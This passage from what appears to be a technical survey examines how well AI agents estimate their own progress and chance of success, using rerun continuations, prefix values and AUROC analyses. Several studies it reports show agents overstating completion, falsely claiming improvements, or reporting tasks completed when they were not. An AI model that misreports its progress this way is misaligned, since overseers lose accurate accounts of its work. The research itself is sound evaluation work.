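One freight task requires at least 20 actions, and agents may take 30. Six of its fifteen runs failed. In two of those, the agent gave up one action short of success, with progress of 0.95, and in three it ran out of actions at 0.85 to 0.95. In the sixth, the agent committed to a wrong plan it couldn't undo, so no further actions could have finished the task and its progress is undefined. Across all 25 tasks, 95 of the 99 failed runs used up their actions, and these ended a median of three actions from the goal.

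DetourBench could supply the true values for a test of agents' progress estimates, although it doesn't collect such estimates itself. A researcher could stop a run at any step, ask the agent how many more actions the task needs, and compare the answer with the number found by search. The search takes at most 0.27 seconds on the released tasks. The release doesn't include the recorded runs, so the researcher would have to make new ones.

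The question would need careful wording because "how many more actions will you take?" and "what is the smallest number that would do?" have different correct answers. An agent without the map should expect to take more than the minimum, as in the lamp example. Records also stay available once an agent has found them, so true progress in these tasks never falls unless the agent makes an irreversible mistake. The test therefore couldn't show whether agents notice when their progress falls.

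### Progress reports checked against the environment

Yang and colleagues use a household simulation in which an agent can lose progress it has made. At each step, the agent lists the task requirements that currently hold, and the researchers compare the list with the simulator's state. Late in the run, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Overestimation was smaller early on, perhaps because few requirements hold then and an agent that reports none is usually right.

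The agents also classified the latest step as progress, no change or regression. They recognised progress fairly well, but often reported progress when nothing had changed and often missed regressions. In one run, a DeepSeek model picked up a mop, and the simulator then made it drop the mop. The model noticed that the mopping had failed but reported "no change" with 99% confidence, overlooking that it no longer held the mop.

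Such mistakes also affected the agents' forecasts. Yang and colleagues found that when a false report of progress came with a revised forecast, predicted final completion rose by 30.6 points on average and forecast accuracy fell by 27.3.

The models' confidence in their lists of met requirements often helped separate correct lists from incorrect ones. The mean within-run AUROC ranged from 0.56 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.95 for GPT-6.1 Terra. For judgements about the latest step, it ranged from 0.50 for Gemini to 0.82 for Terra. Recalibration cut Gemini's ECE on the latest-step judgements to 0.0003, but only by moving all its confidences into a single bin, much like the flat estimator in the ten-run example.

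Wei and colleagues give further evidence that agents have major difficulty judging the effects of their actions. Telling agents whether their last action had worked raised success by 6.8 to 12.4 points, while telling them the true state of every visible object raised it by only 2.1 to 3.6. They also interrupted runs with questions about progress, remaining requirements, object states and positions. Models answered 38.6% to 67.8% correctly, compared with about 97% for people. These figures pool all the question types, so accuracy on progress alone could be higher or lower.

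In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) have customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the true stage, the researchers replay the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read the stage from the environment's state.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
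|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91% to 99% | 6% to 12% | 87% to 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

The scores before acting are somewhat too high because the environment's state doesn't show which of the first two stages the agent is in, so either tag counts as correct. GPT-6 Astra's replies had a formatting wrapper that would have reduced all its scores to zero, so its figures were calculated without the wrapper.

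Most of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage that the agent had already left, so these agents understated their progress, whereas the household agents overstated theirs. GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion also understate its progress. Some of these errors may reflect how the model interpreted the tag, because certain tasks end with a transfer to a human, and a model might reasonably not call the customer's problem "completed" at that point.

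A wrong or missing tag can have causes other than poor self-knowledge. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave every model the same scripted histories to answer from. Most failures were missing tags, or tool calls where a report was due. When they withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. A model could have taken "completed" to mean that its own share of the work was over.

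For open-ended goals, the log may contain no evidence of whether the agent made progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise a piece of work and measured the result with simulated users the agent couldn't access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured change was zero or negative. A separate judge read the full text and every change, yet 44% of the cycles it accepted had made the work worse. The judge no longer accepted false progress on a task where the work itself showed whether it was successful. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that replaying text can't test progress estimates when the result depends on people or systems outside the text.

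### Reassessing progress after the outcome

When a task has no map and no list of subgoals, researchers can have a model label the steps after the run. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes RePro, a method that uses such labels to train agents. The study began with a pilot on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. Before each action, the agent estimated its progress as a percentage and gave a short reason, and the estimate then became part of the prompt for the next action.

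| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimate | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Direct estimate | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Estimate guided by labelled examples | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Same examples with random labels | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Asking the agent directly for its progress lowered task success by 3.9 and 6.5 points. In one case, the agent estimated its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had selected. Inserting random percentages with made-up reasons also lowered success, so part of the harm may come from the added text and not from bad estimates. The pilot confirms that questioning an agent during a run can change the run.

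The labelled examples came from earlier successful runs, which the same model had annotated with knowledge of the outcome. They helped, but examples with random labels produced part of the gain, and accurate labels added only about 2 points over random ones, or five of the 256 tasks. The comparison with direct estimates is also confounded, because the direct estimator saw the whole interaction, including its own earlier estimates, while the guided one saw only the task, the current page and the examples.

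RePro turns hindsight into a training signal. While acting, the agent gives an estimate $\tilde p_t$ at each step. After the run, it reads the full trajectory and the outcome and gives a revised estimate $p_t$ for every step. Training starts with example reassessments written by DeepSeek-V4. Reinforcement learning then rewards task success, agreement between $\tilde p_t$ and $p_t$, and increases in the revised estimate:

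$$r_p(t)=\beta\,(p_{t+1}-p_t)$$

Over a whole run, these increases add up to $\beta(p_T-p_1)$, so the values in between affect which steps get the credit but not the total.

On WebShop, RePro raised average success from 67.2% to 76.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 68.2% to 79.7% for the 3-billion version and from 74.7% to 80.5% for the 7-billion version. The baseline was an agent that also estimated its progress during training but had no hindsight. An ablation that kept the initial examples but removed the hindsight rewards lost 4.7 to 6.6 points of peak success, so the rewards seem to account for a good part of the gain. They weren't always necessary, since the 7-billion model did just as well on ALFWorld's text-based household tasks with a simple penalty for badly formatted progress reports (97.8%, against 97.5% with RePro).

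A higher task success rate doesn't show that the agent's estimates of progress became more accurate. Ma and colleagues report that the gap in estimated progress between successful and failed runs grew from 1.1 to 31.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. However, the 1.1-point gap comes from estimates the baseline made while acting, and the 31.6-point gap comes from estimates RePro made after it knew the outcome. The prompt for RePro's estimates also instructs the model to end near 100 if the run succeeded. A fair test would compare estimates that both agents made while acting.

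Hindsight estimates also can't serve as true values for progress. Suppose two runs are identical up to step 5, but the agent then buys the right shirt in one and the wrong shirt in the other. Progress at step 5 was the same in both, but a model shown the outcomes may well rate it higher in the successful run.

### Predicting whether the next action will help

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a single proposed action will advance the task. Before the agent acts, a second model, the critic, estimates the probability that it will. After the run, another model reads the whole trajectory and labels each action productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and the majority label is kept. The system stores each action with its label, the feedback from the environment and the critic's original estimate. For each new action,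 the critic sees the two most similar productive cases and the two most similar unproductive ones.

Stored cases improved the critic without retraining. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, they cut ECE from 0.318 to 0.176 and raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.704.

Voting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If each vote were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But five votes that repeated the same misunderstanding would be no better than one. This is a risk here because the actor, the critic and the labeller all use the same underlying model. If the labeller mistook the wrong order for the right one, as the actor did, it would store the action as productive, and the critic would later treat that action as a good precedent.

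To measure the effect of such errors, Zeng and colleagues replaced the votes with labels derived from reference solutions. The votes achieved 95% of the ECE improvement that these labels achieved on Mind2Web, but only 61% on AMEX, a set of phone tasks. Wrong labels may not explain the whole difference, because changing the labels also changes which cases the critic receives.

On these two benchmarks, the reference labels count an action as productive only if it matches the recorded solution, so a valid alternative counts as a failure. A more permissive model judge agreed with the labels on 74% to 82% of steps, and most of the disagreements were actions that only the judge counted as productive. For example, the judge and the labels could differ on opening a wrong order to rule it out.

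In one Mind2Web test, only 19.4% of the steps were productive according to the reference labels. Estimating 0.194 for every step would give a Brier score of 0.156 (lower is better). If the share of productive steps was similar for all three models tested, this would beat the critic's scores on that benchmark with each of them, which ranged from 0.169 to 0.294. The critic's estimates could still help decide which steps to check, since setting aside the half with the lowest estimates raised the productive share of the rest to 28.8%.

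## Measuring the true chance of success by rerunning from the same point

When an agent puts its chance of success at 70%, the estimate covers all the ways its run could end, but the log shows only one of them. That outcome may have been an unlikely one, so it can't show whether the estimate was right. Researchers can measure the chance of success by restarting the agent from the same point many times and counting how often it succeeds.

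### What one outcome leaves open

The formula that proves the Brier score strictly proper also separates an estimator's error from luck. If the true chance of success from a prefix is $p$, the estimator states $c$, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-Y)^2\bigr]=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The first part is the estimator's own error. The second is luck, and even a perfect estimator can't avoid it.

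If the estimate is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.3, the expected squared error is $0.25+0.21=0.46$, where 0.25 is the squared gap between the estimate and the true chance. A single run gives a squared error of 0.64 if the agent fails and 0.04 if it succeeds. An estimate of 0.8 would get one of the same two scores if the true chance were 0.8, so the 0.25 can't be measured from a single outcome.

Averaging the Brier score over many runs gives the sum of the estimator's error and the randomness in outcomes, but doesn't separate them. Suppose an estimator states 0.5 at every prefix, and half of the runs succeed. If the true chance is 0.5 at every prefix, the estimator is perfect. If the true chance is 0.9 at half of the prefixes and 0.1 at the other half, the estimator fails to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. It is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 in both cases, but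 in the second, 0.16 of that score is the estimator's error.

Luck also limits discrimination. If half of the prefixes have a true chance of success of 0.6 and the rest 0.4, an estimator that outputs exactly these chances has an AUROC of only 0.60. The mid-run assessors tested by Kaddour and colleagues scored between 0.49 and 0.64. They may have judged the runs badly, or the outcomes of many runs may still have been undecided at that point. Li and colleagues describe how this happens in web search, where agents often abandon one search direction for another, so a run can succeed after a low estimate that was reasonable when the agent gave it.

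Single outcomes are good enough for training because luck averages out over many runs. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewards an agent for step-by-step confidence that matches the outcome of its run. Training on recorded runs from three text environments raised the AUROC of that confidence from near random guessing to between 0.68 and 0.85. The estimates therefore improved on average, but this result doesn't show how far any one of them was from the true chance of success.

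### Prefix values

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured these chances for coding agents. Their definition of the prefix value takes the remaining budget into account:

$$V(h_t)=\Pr\bigl(Y=1\mid h_t,\ \pi,\ \text{budget } B-t\bigr)$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\pi$ the agent and $B$ the total number of steps allowed. At the start of a run, the prefix value is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is zero. A continuation is a fresh run from $h_t$, and the share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of $V(h_t)$.

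The researchers wanted to know where failed runs go wrong and did not ask the agents for their own estimates. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each, with a limit of 100 steps per run. The agent solved the task in 68% of runs.

Most tasks were too easy or too hard to be informative. The agent solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues therefore restricted their curves to failed runs on the 21 tasks that it had solved two to six times, where a run started with a real chance of success. This left 47 trajectories from only 18 tasks. They then repeated the study with a weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its runs, and obtained 60 more trajectories.

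### Rebuilding the exact state

Shen and colleagues rebuild the environment by starting a fresh container (an isolated copy of the original software) and rerunning the logged commands in order. After each command, they compare the output, return code and set of changed files with the log. Before comparing, they use 26 fixed rules to mask values that always differ, such as times, temporary file names and memory addresses. At the first mismatch, they discard the trajectory and draw another of the same kind.

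Where the replay succeeds, they save the container at step 0, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the end. To run a continuation, they load a saved container and give the agent its recorded messages up to that point with nothing added, so the agent sees the same run continuing. The model then samples new output, so continuations from the same point can differ. They score each result with the benchmark's own tests.

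Of 94 trajectories, 70 replayed successfully and 24 did not. The first mismatch came at a median of step 17 and was nearly always in the printed output. Typical causes were random tokens and unordered collections, which print in a different order each time. Of the 70 successful replays, 28 matched exactly, 32 matched only after their lines were sorted, and 10 matched only when the order of characters was ignored.

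Saving the environment during the original run avoids re-execution. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, saves all changes to the disk, along with the agent's context, after every turn. This would probably have rescued most of the 24 lost trajectories, but it can't be applied to existing logs. It also depends on *SPROUT*'s ban on background processes, which ensures that everything that persists between turns is on the disk.

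Checkpoints for an agent that works in a web browser need to include memory as well as files, because half-filled forms exist only in memory. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves the running processes too, including the browser's memory, though it has to close open network connections on restoring. It compares screens and test results before and after, but acknowledges that these checks don't prove that the two states are the same. *RippleCP* (2026) saves only the workspace files and the transcript, leaving out running processes, installed packages and version history. A continuation from such a checkpoint may fail because it lacks something the original agent had.

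Conversations need different treatment because a logged reply may not fit what the agent says in a rerun. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether agents can recover from errors, uses a simulated user that writes a new reply every time. The measured chance of success then depends on the simulated user as well as the agent.

### Why one curve takes 331 continuations

Plotting prefix values along a run requires many continuations from each of many points. Testing every step of a 75-step run 32 times would take 2,400 continuations. Shen and colleagues use an adaptive schedule that starts with widely spaced steps, then concentrates on places where the chance of success seems to fall.

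| Stage | Procedure | Continuations per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Run 8 from every saved point | 111 |
| Bisection | Where neighbouring points differ by 0.25 or more, test the midpoint, then halve again | 35 |
| Confirmation | Raise both sides of the largest drop to 32 | 72 |
| Point of no return | Raise points with no successes to 24 | 58 |
| Judges' labels | Run 16 before and 16 after each step that a judge blamed | 55 |

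The total is 331 per curve on average, or 15,576 for all 47 curves. The last stage is needed only to test the judges, so a curve without it takes about 276.

The standard error of an estimate from $K$ continuations is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the true chance of success. With 8 continuations, that is 0.18 for a true chance of 0.5 and 0.16 for 0.3. With 32, it is 0.09 and 0.08. The difference between the estimates at two points has a larger standard error than either estimate. If the chance drops from 0.6 to 0.3 in one step, the measured drop has a standard error of 0.24 with 8 continuations at each point and 0.12 with 32. Screening with 8 continuations can therefore help identify where to look, but it can't establish that a drop of this size is real.

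The raw curves are noisy. On 33 of the 47, the measured chance of success rises by at least 0.25 at least once between neighbouring points. Shen and colleagues consider only two of these rises to be real recoveries. To locate the losses, they fit a curve that can only stay level or fall, which flattens those two recoveries along with the noise. A test of an agent's confidence should use the raw values, because an agent that has recovered is right to become more confident.

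The point of no return is meant to be the earliest step from which the chance of success stays low for the rest of the run. Shen and colleagues certify a step if the upper 95% confidence limit on its prefix value is below 0.15. With 24 continuations, the limit is 0.10 if all of them fail and 0.19 if one succeeds, so a step is certified only if all 24 fail. The agent can still have a small chance of success from a certified step.

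The certificates look less secure than Shen and colleagues suggest. On four of the 47 curves, the largest drop comes after the certified point, when the chance of success should already have been low. In one of these runs, on the documentation tool Sphinx, they certify step 76 as the point of no return, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. Their definition requires the limit to hold at every later step as well, but the schedule apparently certifies a point without checking this.

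### Early mistakes and gradual losses

The decisive step, where the curve falls furthest, came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run for the stronger agent and 27% for the weaker one. In 35 of the stronger agent's 47 runs, it came at or before the first code edit. Usually the agent was only reading files at that step, and its idea of the fault changed.

One run on the plotting library Matplotlib shows this. By the end of step 5, the agent had read the class that contained the fault, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the problem must be in a different class and ran a harmless search for it. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded.

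Most failures were more gradual than this one. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, and "erosion" otherwise. The stronger agent had 17 cliffs and 30 erosions, and the weaker one had 20 and 40. In one eroding run on the algebra library SymPy, 6 of 8 continuations from step 5 succeeded, as did 20 of 32 from step 7. The chance of success then gradually disappeared over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a wrong idea.

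The position of the decisive step in any one run is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their schedule on curves with a known largest drop, it found the right step in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%. Eroding runs were harder because they have several small drops of similar size. The finding that losses usually come early is more reliable, because an error of a few steps barely changes the median.

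### How judges' labels compare

Researchers often locate failures by having a person or language model read the trajectory and mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four OpenAI models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. The models named a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times. Only 7 of the 162 labels fell on the decisive step or within the short range of steps the schedule had narrowed it to.

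That comparison is harsh, because the decisive step is so hard to locate that even a flawless judge would often disagree with the one identified. The direct measurements are better evidence. The labels covered 95 distinct steps for which the researchers ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after the step.

| Measured drop at the labelled step | Steps |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Less than 0.2 | 27 |
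| 0.2 or more | 4 |

With 16 continuations on each side, a real drop of 0.1 would often go unnoticed, so some of the 64 steps may have lowered the chance of success slightly. Others came so late that the agent already had almost no chance of success. But large drops at labelled steps were clearly rare. The weaker agent's runs were similar, with no measured drop at 63% of the labels. A human annotator's labels were not much better, since 5 of the 10 that could be tested showed no drop.

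The labels still contain some information. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of the label from either GPT-6 judge, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. According to Shen and colleagues, judges tend to mark the place where the agent states a wrong diagnosis in full or acts on it, often after the loss has already occurred. The GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

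Research on self-knowledge therefore can't use a judge's label in place of a measured chance of success. If an agent's confidence stayed at 0.6 through a step that a judge had marked as the first mistake, the agent would appear to have missed its error. But at two thirds of the steps with these labels, the measured chance hadn't fallen either.

### What the curves leave out

A quarter of the trajectories couldn't be replayed, and replay failed more often for some kinds of runs than others. It worked for 90% of the runs that reached the step limit but only 60% of the longer runs that ended in a submission. Some commands, such as certain test runs, print different values each time, so trajectories in which the agent uses them often are more likely to be excluded from the sample.

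The remaining step budget also shrinks along the curve, so a continuation from step 90 has only ten steps left. The stronger agent ran out of steps in 31% of its continuations, and the weaker one in 58%. When the researchers repeated the screening of ten trajectories with the full 100 steps, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position in six and moved later in four. A late drop in the success rate can therefore mean that the agent ran out of steps. To estimate the same quantity, the agent has to know how many steps it has left.

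Each curve also applies to only one agent and one budget. Shen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode off and a fixed level of randomness. When one model estimates another's chance of success, the estimate should be compared with the prefix value of the model doing the task.

The checks on the method are encouraging but limited. Repeating the screening at 30 points with new random seeds gave a median difference of zero between the two rounds. But at half of those points neither round had any successes, and most of them lay in the later part of a run, where the rounds agree more easily. The largest difference was 0.38.

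### Comparing stated probabilities with prefix values

The same continuations could test an agent's self-estimates. A researcher would ask the agent for its probability of success at each chosen prefix and compare it with the share of continuations that succeed. The continuations should start from a history that excludes the question and its answer.

The measured share $\hat p$ contains noise of its own, which adds $p(1-p)/K$ to the expected squared difference. An unbiased estimate of the estimator's error subtracts that amount:

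$$(c-\hat p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K-1}$$

Suppose an agent had stated 0.8 after both step 5 and step 6 of the Matplotlib run. The logged run failed, so the log alone gives an error of 0.64 each time. With the continuations, the estimated error is 0.26 after step 5 and 0.64 after step 6. The agent was overconfident at both points, but much more so after step 6, and the continuations show that it should have lowered its estimate.

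Two continuations per prefix, rather than 32, are enough when averaging over many prefixes. If their outcomes are $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the formula reduces to $(c-Y_1)(c-Y_2)$. For $c=0.8$ and $p=0.3$, the product is 0.64 when both fail (49% of the time), −0.16 when one succeeds (42%) and 0.04 when both do (9%). The average is 0.25, which equals $(c-p)^2$, the part that couldn't be estimated from one outcome. Kaddour and colleagues questioned their assessors at three points in each of 100 runs. Adding two continuations at every point would take 600 further runs per model, fewer than Shen and colleagues needed for two of their curves.

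The prefixes should come from successful runs as well as failed ones. The existing curves use prefixes only from failed runs. Testing an agent on those prefixes would show how it judges its chances when a run is going badly, but not whether it is too pessimistic when a run is going well.

A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that compares an agent's mid-run estimates with prefix values. Several studies make part of this comparison. *Blind Spots* compares estimates with success rates over repeated attempts, but only estimates made before the run starts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) shows models the right answer to a question, has them predict how often they will answer it correctly, and checks the predictions against repeated sampling.

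Other studies run continuations from the middle of a written chain of reasoning, but the estimate they check comes from a different model or a trained component. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses eight continuations per prefix to check a reward model that scores reasoning steps. *Hista and Numca* (2026) checks the value estimates used in reinforcement learning against large numbers of continuations. The networks that a common training method uses for these estimates were often no more informative than a simplistic baseline. Text prefixes are easy to restart from because there is no environment to rebuild.

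### Confidence that follows the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) came closest to the missing experiment in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They gave models the same question with different amounts of evidence, sampled ten answers for each version and used the share that were correct as the true chance of success. The models had to judge their chances before answering. The tasks were medical diagnoses and questions that require combining facts from three paragraphs.

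In one case, a newborn has an intestinal obstruction, and only a biopsy can confirm the cause. The figures are for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to answering now instead of asking for more information.

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
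| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained model was nearly certain throughout. After the researchers trained it to predict the measured success rates, its confidence rose only when the biopsy result arrived and settled the question, though it was still too high before then. On questions built as a chain of three facts, the untrained model's confidence reached 0.71 after the first two facts, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time at that point. Training lowered that confidence to 0.16.

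Li, Shung and Stadie split the squared error again, into the error in a problem's average chance of success and the error in how that chance changes between versions of the problem. A model that always states a problem's average success rate is perfectly calibrated and makes no error in the average, but its estimate doesn't change with the evidence. A coding agent could do the same by recognising that a task is hard and then not updating its estimate during the run.

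They therefore also measure the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in the success rate on the same problem. For Kimi K2.6, that correlation was between 0.25 and 0.41 on the three datasets when the model stated its confidence as a number, and between 0.47 and 0.63 with the trained confidence. The same measure could show whether the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed in agents followed a real decline in their chances of success. But the results on questions may not carry over to agents, because the evidence in an agent's run also depends on the agent's earlier choices, and the agent can still change course.

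### Comparing cost intervals with the spread of costs

Each continuation also shows how many tokens the rest of the run used. The token counts from one prefix form a distribution, and a 90% interval should contain 90% of it. In the search for Tolkien's college, the example interval after the first turn was 450 to 700 tokens, and the logged run used another 570, which counts as a hit. Suppose ten continuations from that point used 310, 380, 430, 480, 520, 570, 640, 760, 900 and 1,400 tokens. Only four of them fall within the interval, so it is much too narrow for a 90% interval, and the logged run fell inside it partly by luck.

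In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored simulated robot arms to 10,083 saved points and ran 128,340 continuations, recording the success and length of each. They ran four continuations from each point, and raised this to sixteen where the chance of success seemed close to their threshold. Their published estimates of success are deliberately cautious, so two successes in four count as about 0.35. That suits a decision about whether a robot can still recover, but a test of calibration needs the raw success rate, here 0.5, because even a perfect estimator would look overconfident when compared with the cautious figure.

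Existing studies that repeat language agents' runs start each run from the beginning of the task. Ouyang and colleagues ran their 48 repeated tasks 8 or 16 times each and found a wide spread in token use on all four benchmarks. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that the spread on coding tasks grows almost in proportion to average token use. The typical geometric standard deviation was 1.29 to 1.40, so about two thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 of the task's typical token use. If token use follows a lognormal distribution, a well-calibrated 90% interval for a task that typically takes 100,000 tokens would run from roughly 60,000 to 165,000. An agent that predicts a much narrower range before starting is overconfident, because repeated runs of the same task vary more than that.

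Continuations from later prefixes would show how quickly this range should narrow as the work proceeds. They would need a budget large enough to avoid cutting runs short. Researchers would also have to separate successful continuations from failed ones. An agent that gives up early uses few tokens, and pooling its token count with those of finished repairs would make an accurate estimate of the tokens needed for success look too high.

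## Step position, task difficulty and repeated measurements in the scores

An AUROC of 0.8 over all the prefixes in a set of logs may reflect only that some tasks are easier than others, or that long runs usually fail. An estimator can use both facts to predict success without being able to tell whether the current attempt is going well.

### An estimator that only counts steps

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task twice each and states its confidence with every action.

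| Run | Task | Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | success | 2 |
| 2 | Easy | success | 3 |
| 3 | Hard | success | 3 |
| 4 | Hard | failure | 10 |

A step counter that ignores the task and the results could output a confidence of 95% at step 1, 90% at step 2 and so on. The successful runs have eight steps in total and the failed run has ten, which makes 80 pairs of one step from a successful run and one from the failed run. Seven of the failed run's ten steps come later than any step in the successful runs, so the step counter has an AUROC of 0.86.

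In real logs, step count can be a strong or a misleading predictor of whether a run succeeds. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 coding agents and found that each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Each agent tends to fail on harder tasks, which take more steps whatever the outcome.

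A step's position can also help locate mistakes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the labelled decisive step lay, on average, 98% of the way through the failed runs in its collection of agent logs. Always naming the last step is therefore a strong baseline on those logs.

### Four ways to compare steps

Hathidara calculates AUROC in four ways, which differ in the steps they compare:

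- **Pooled:** any step from a successful run with any step from a failed run.
- **Between tasks:** the same pairs, but with every estimate replaced by the mean estimate for its task. Only the ranking of tasks affects the score.
- **Within a task:** steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.
- **Within a task at the same step:** only estimates given at the same step number of the same task, which also removes step position.

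If $A_s$ is the AUROC for task $s$ alone and $A_{s,t}$ the AUROC for step $t$ of that task, the last two are averages:

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s\in M}A_s \qquad\qquad A_{\text{same step}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,t)\in C}A_{s,t}$$

$M$ contains the tasks with at least one successful and one failed attempt. $C$ contains the task-step pairs at which at least one attempt of each kind was still running.

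The example gives these scores for the step counter and two other estimators. One uses only which task is easy. The other outputs 60% everywhere, except that it detects a mistake at step 3 of run 4 and outputs 20% from then on.

| Estimator | Pooled | Between tasks | Within a task | Same task and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts steps | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Knows which task is easy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
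| Notices the mistake | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The estimator that detects the mistake and the step counter get nearly the same pooled score. The step counter drops to chance only in the same-step comparison. It scores well even between tasks, because the long failed run lowers its mean estimate for the hard task. Hathidara therefore also reports scores for the first three steps alone, where step position gives almost no information about the outcome.

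Both comparisons within a task need at least one success and one failure, so they can't use a task that was attempted only once or whose attempts all ended the same way. A task with success rate $q$ has both outcomes in $n$ attempts with probability $1-q^n-(1-q)^n$. For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, this probability is only 47% with six attempts.

### How far task difficulty can carry a score

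Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why a pooled score says so little about individual attempts. If $\lambda$ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both runs attempt the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda A_{\text{same task}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{different tasks}}$$

With one attempt per task, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled score comes entirely from comparisons between different tasks. Repeated attempts change this very little in a large benchmark. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but 0.50 within each task. In this example, 18 of the 100 success-failure pairs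 come from the same task. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts at each, only 0.07% of pairs did.

On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a predictor that used only the same model's failure rate on the same task in its other runs reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Predictors trained to read the runs themselves did much worse, with 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within a task after five turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested trained predictors, not agents' estimates of their own chances, but pooled scores are calculated the same way for both.

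Failures were also harder to predict for stronger agents. Across 17 models, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in ways other than capability, but results from a small model may well overstate how predictable a frontier model's failures are.

Leaving the current run out of its task's success rate prevents its outcome from leaking into its own prediction, but it ranks failed runs above successful ones within the task. If six of ten runs succeed, each successful run gets a score of 5/9 and each failed run gets 6/9. As Bulut points out, the within-task AUROC is then exactly 0, although the predictor has no information about individual runs. Using the full success rate for all ten runs gives the correct value of 0.5.

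The pooling problem affects the mid-run scores from Kaddour and colleagues, who recorded one run for each of their 100 tasks. Gemini's AUROC of 0.64 at the later checkpoints could come entirely from judging which tasks were hard. A study with one run per task can still check whether an estimate improves on a prediction based on the task alone. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 6,727 runs of assistant tasks, using other attempts at each task to measure its difficulty. Difficulty alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, the current run alone gave 0.726, and both together gave 0.923.

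Grouping tasks by difficulty is a coarser control. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times and sorted the tasks into hard, medium and easy groups. In each group, the agent's confidence predicted the outcome better five steps after its last change of search direction than just before it. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But the hard group includes tasks solved twice in eight attempts as well as tasks never solved, so difficulty still varies within it.

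### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a probability of success with each action. The offline part of the study used one recorded run per game from three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). For each prefix of a recorded run, the model produced an action and a confidence. Training rewarded the model for repeating the recorded action, using the required format, and having a small squared error between its confidence and the run's outcome.

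These are the pooled AUROC values on held-out runs:

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Trained confidence | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
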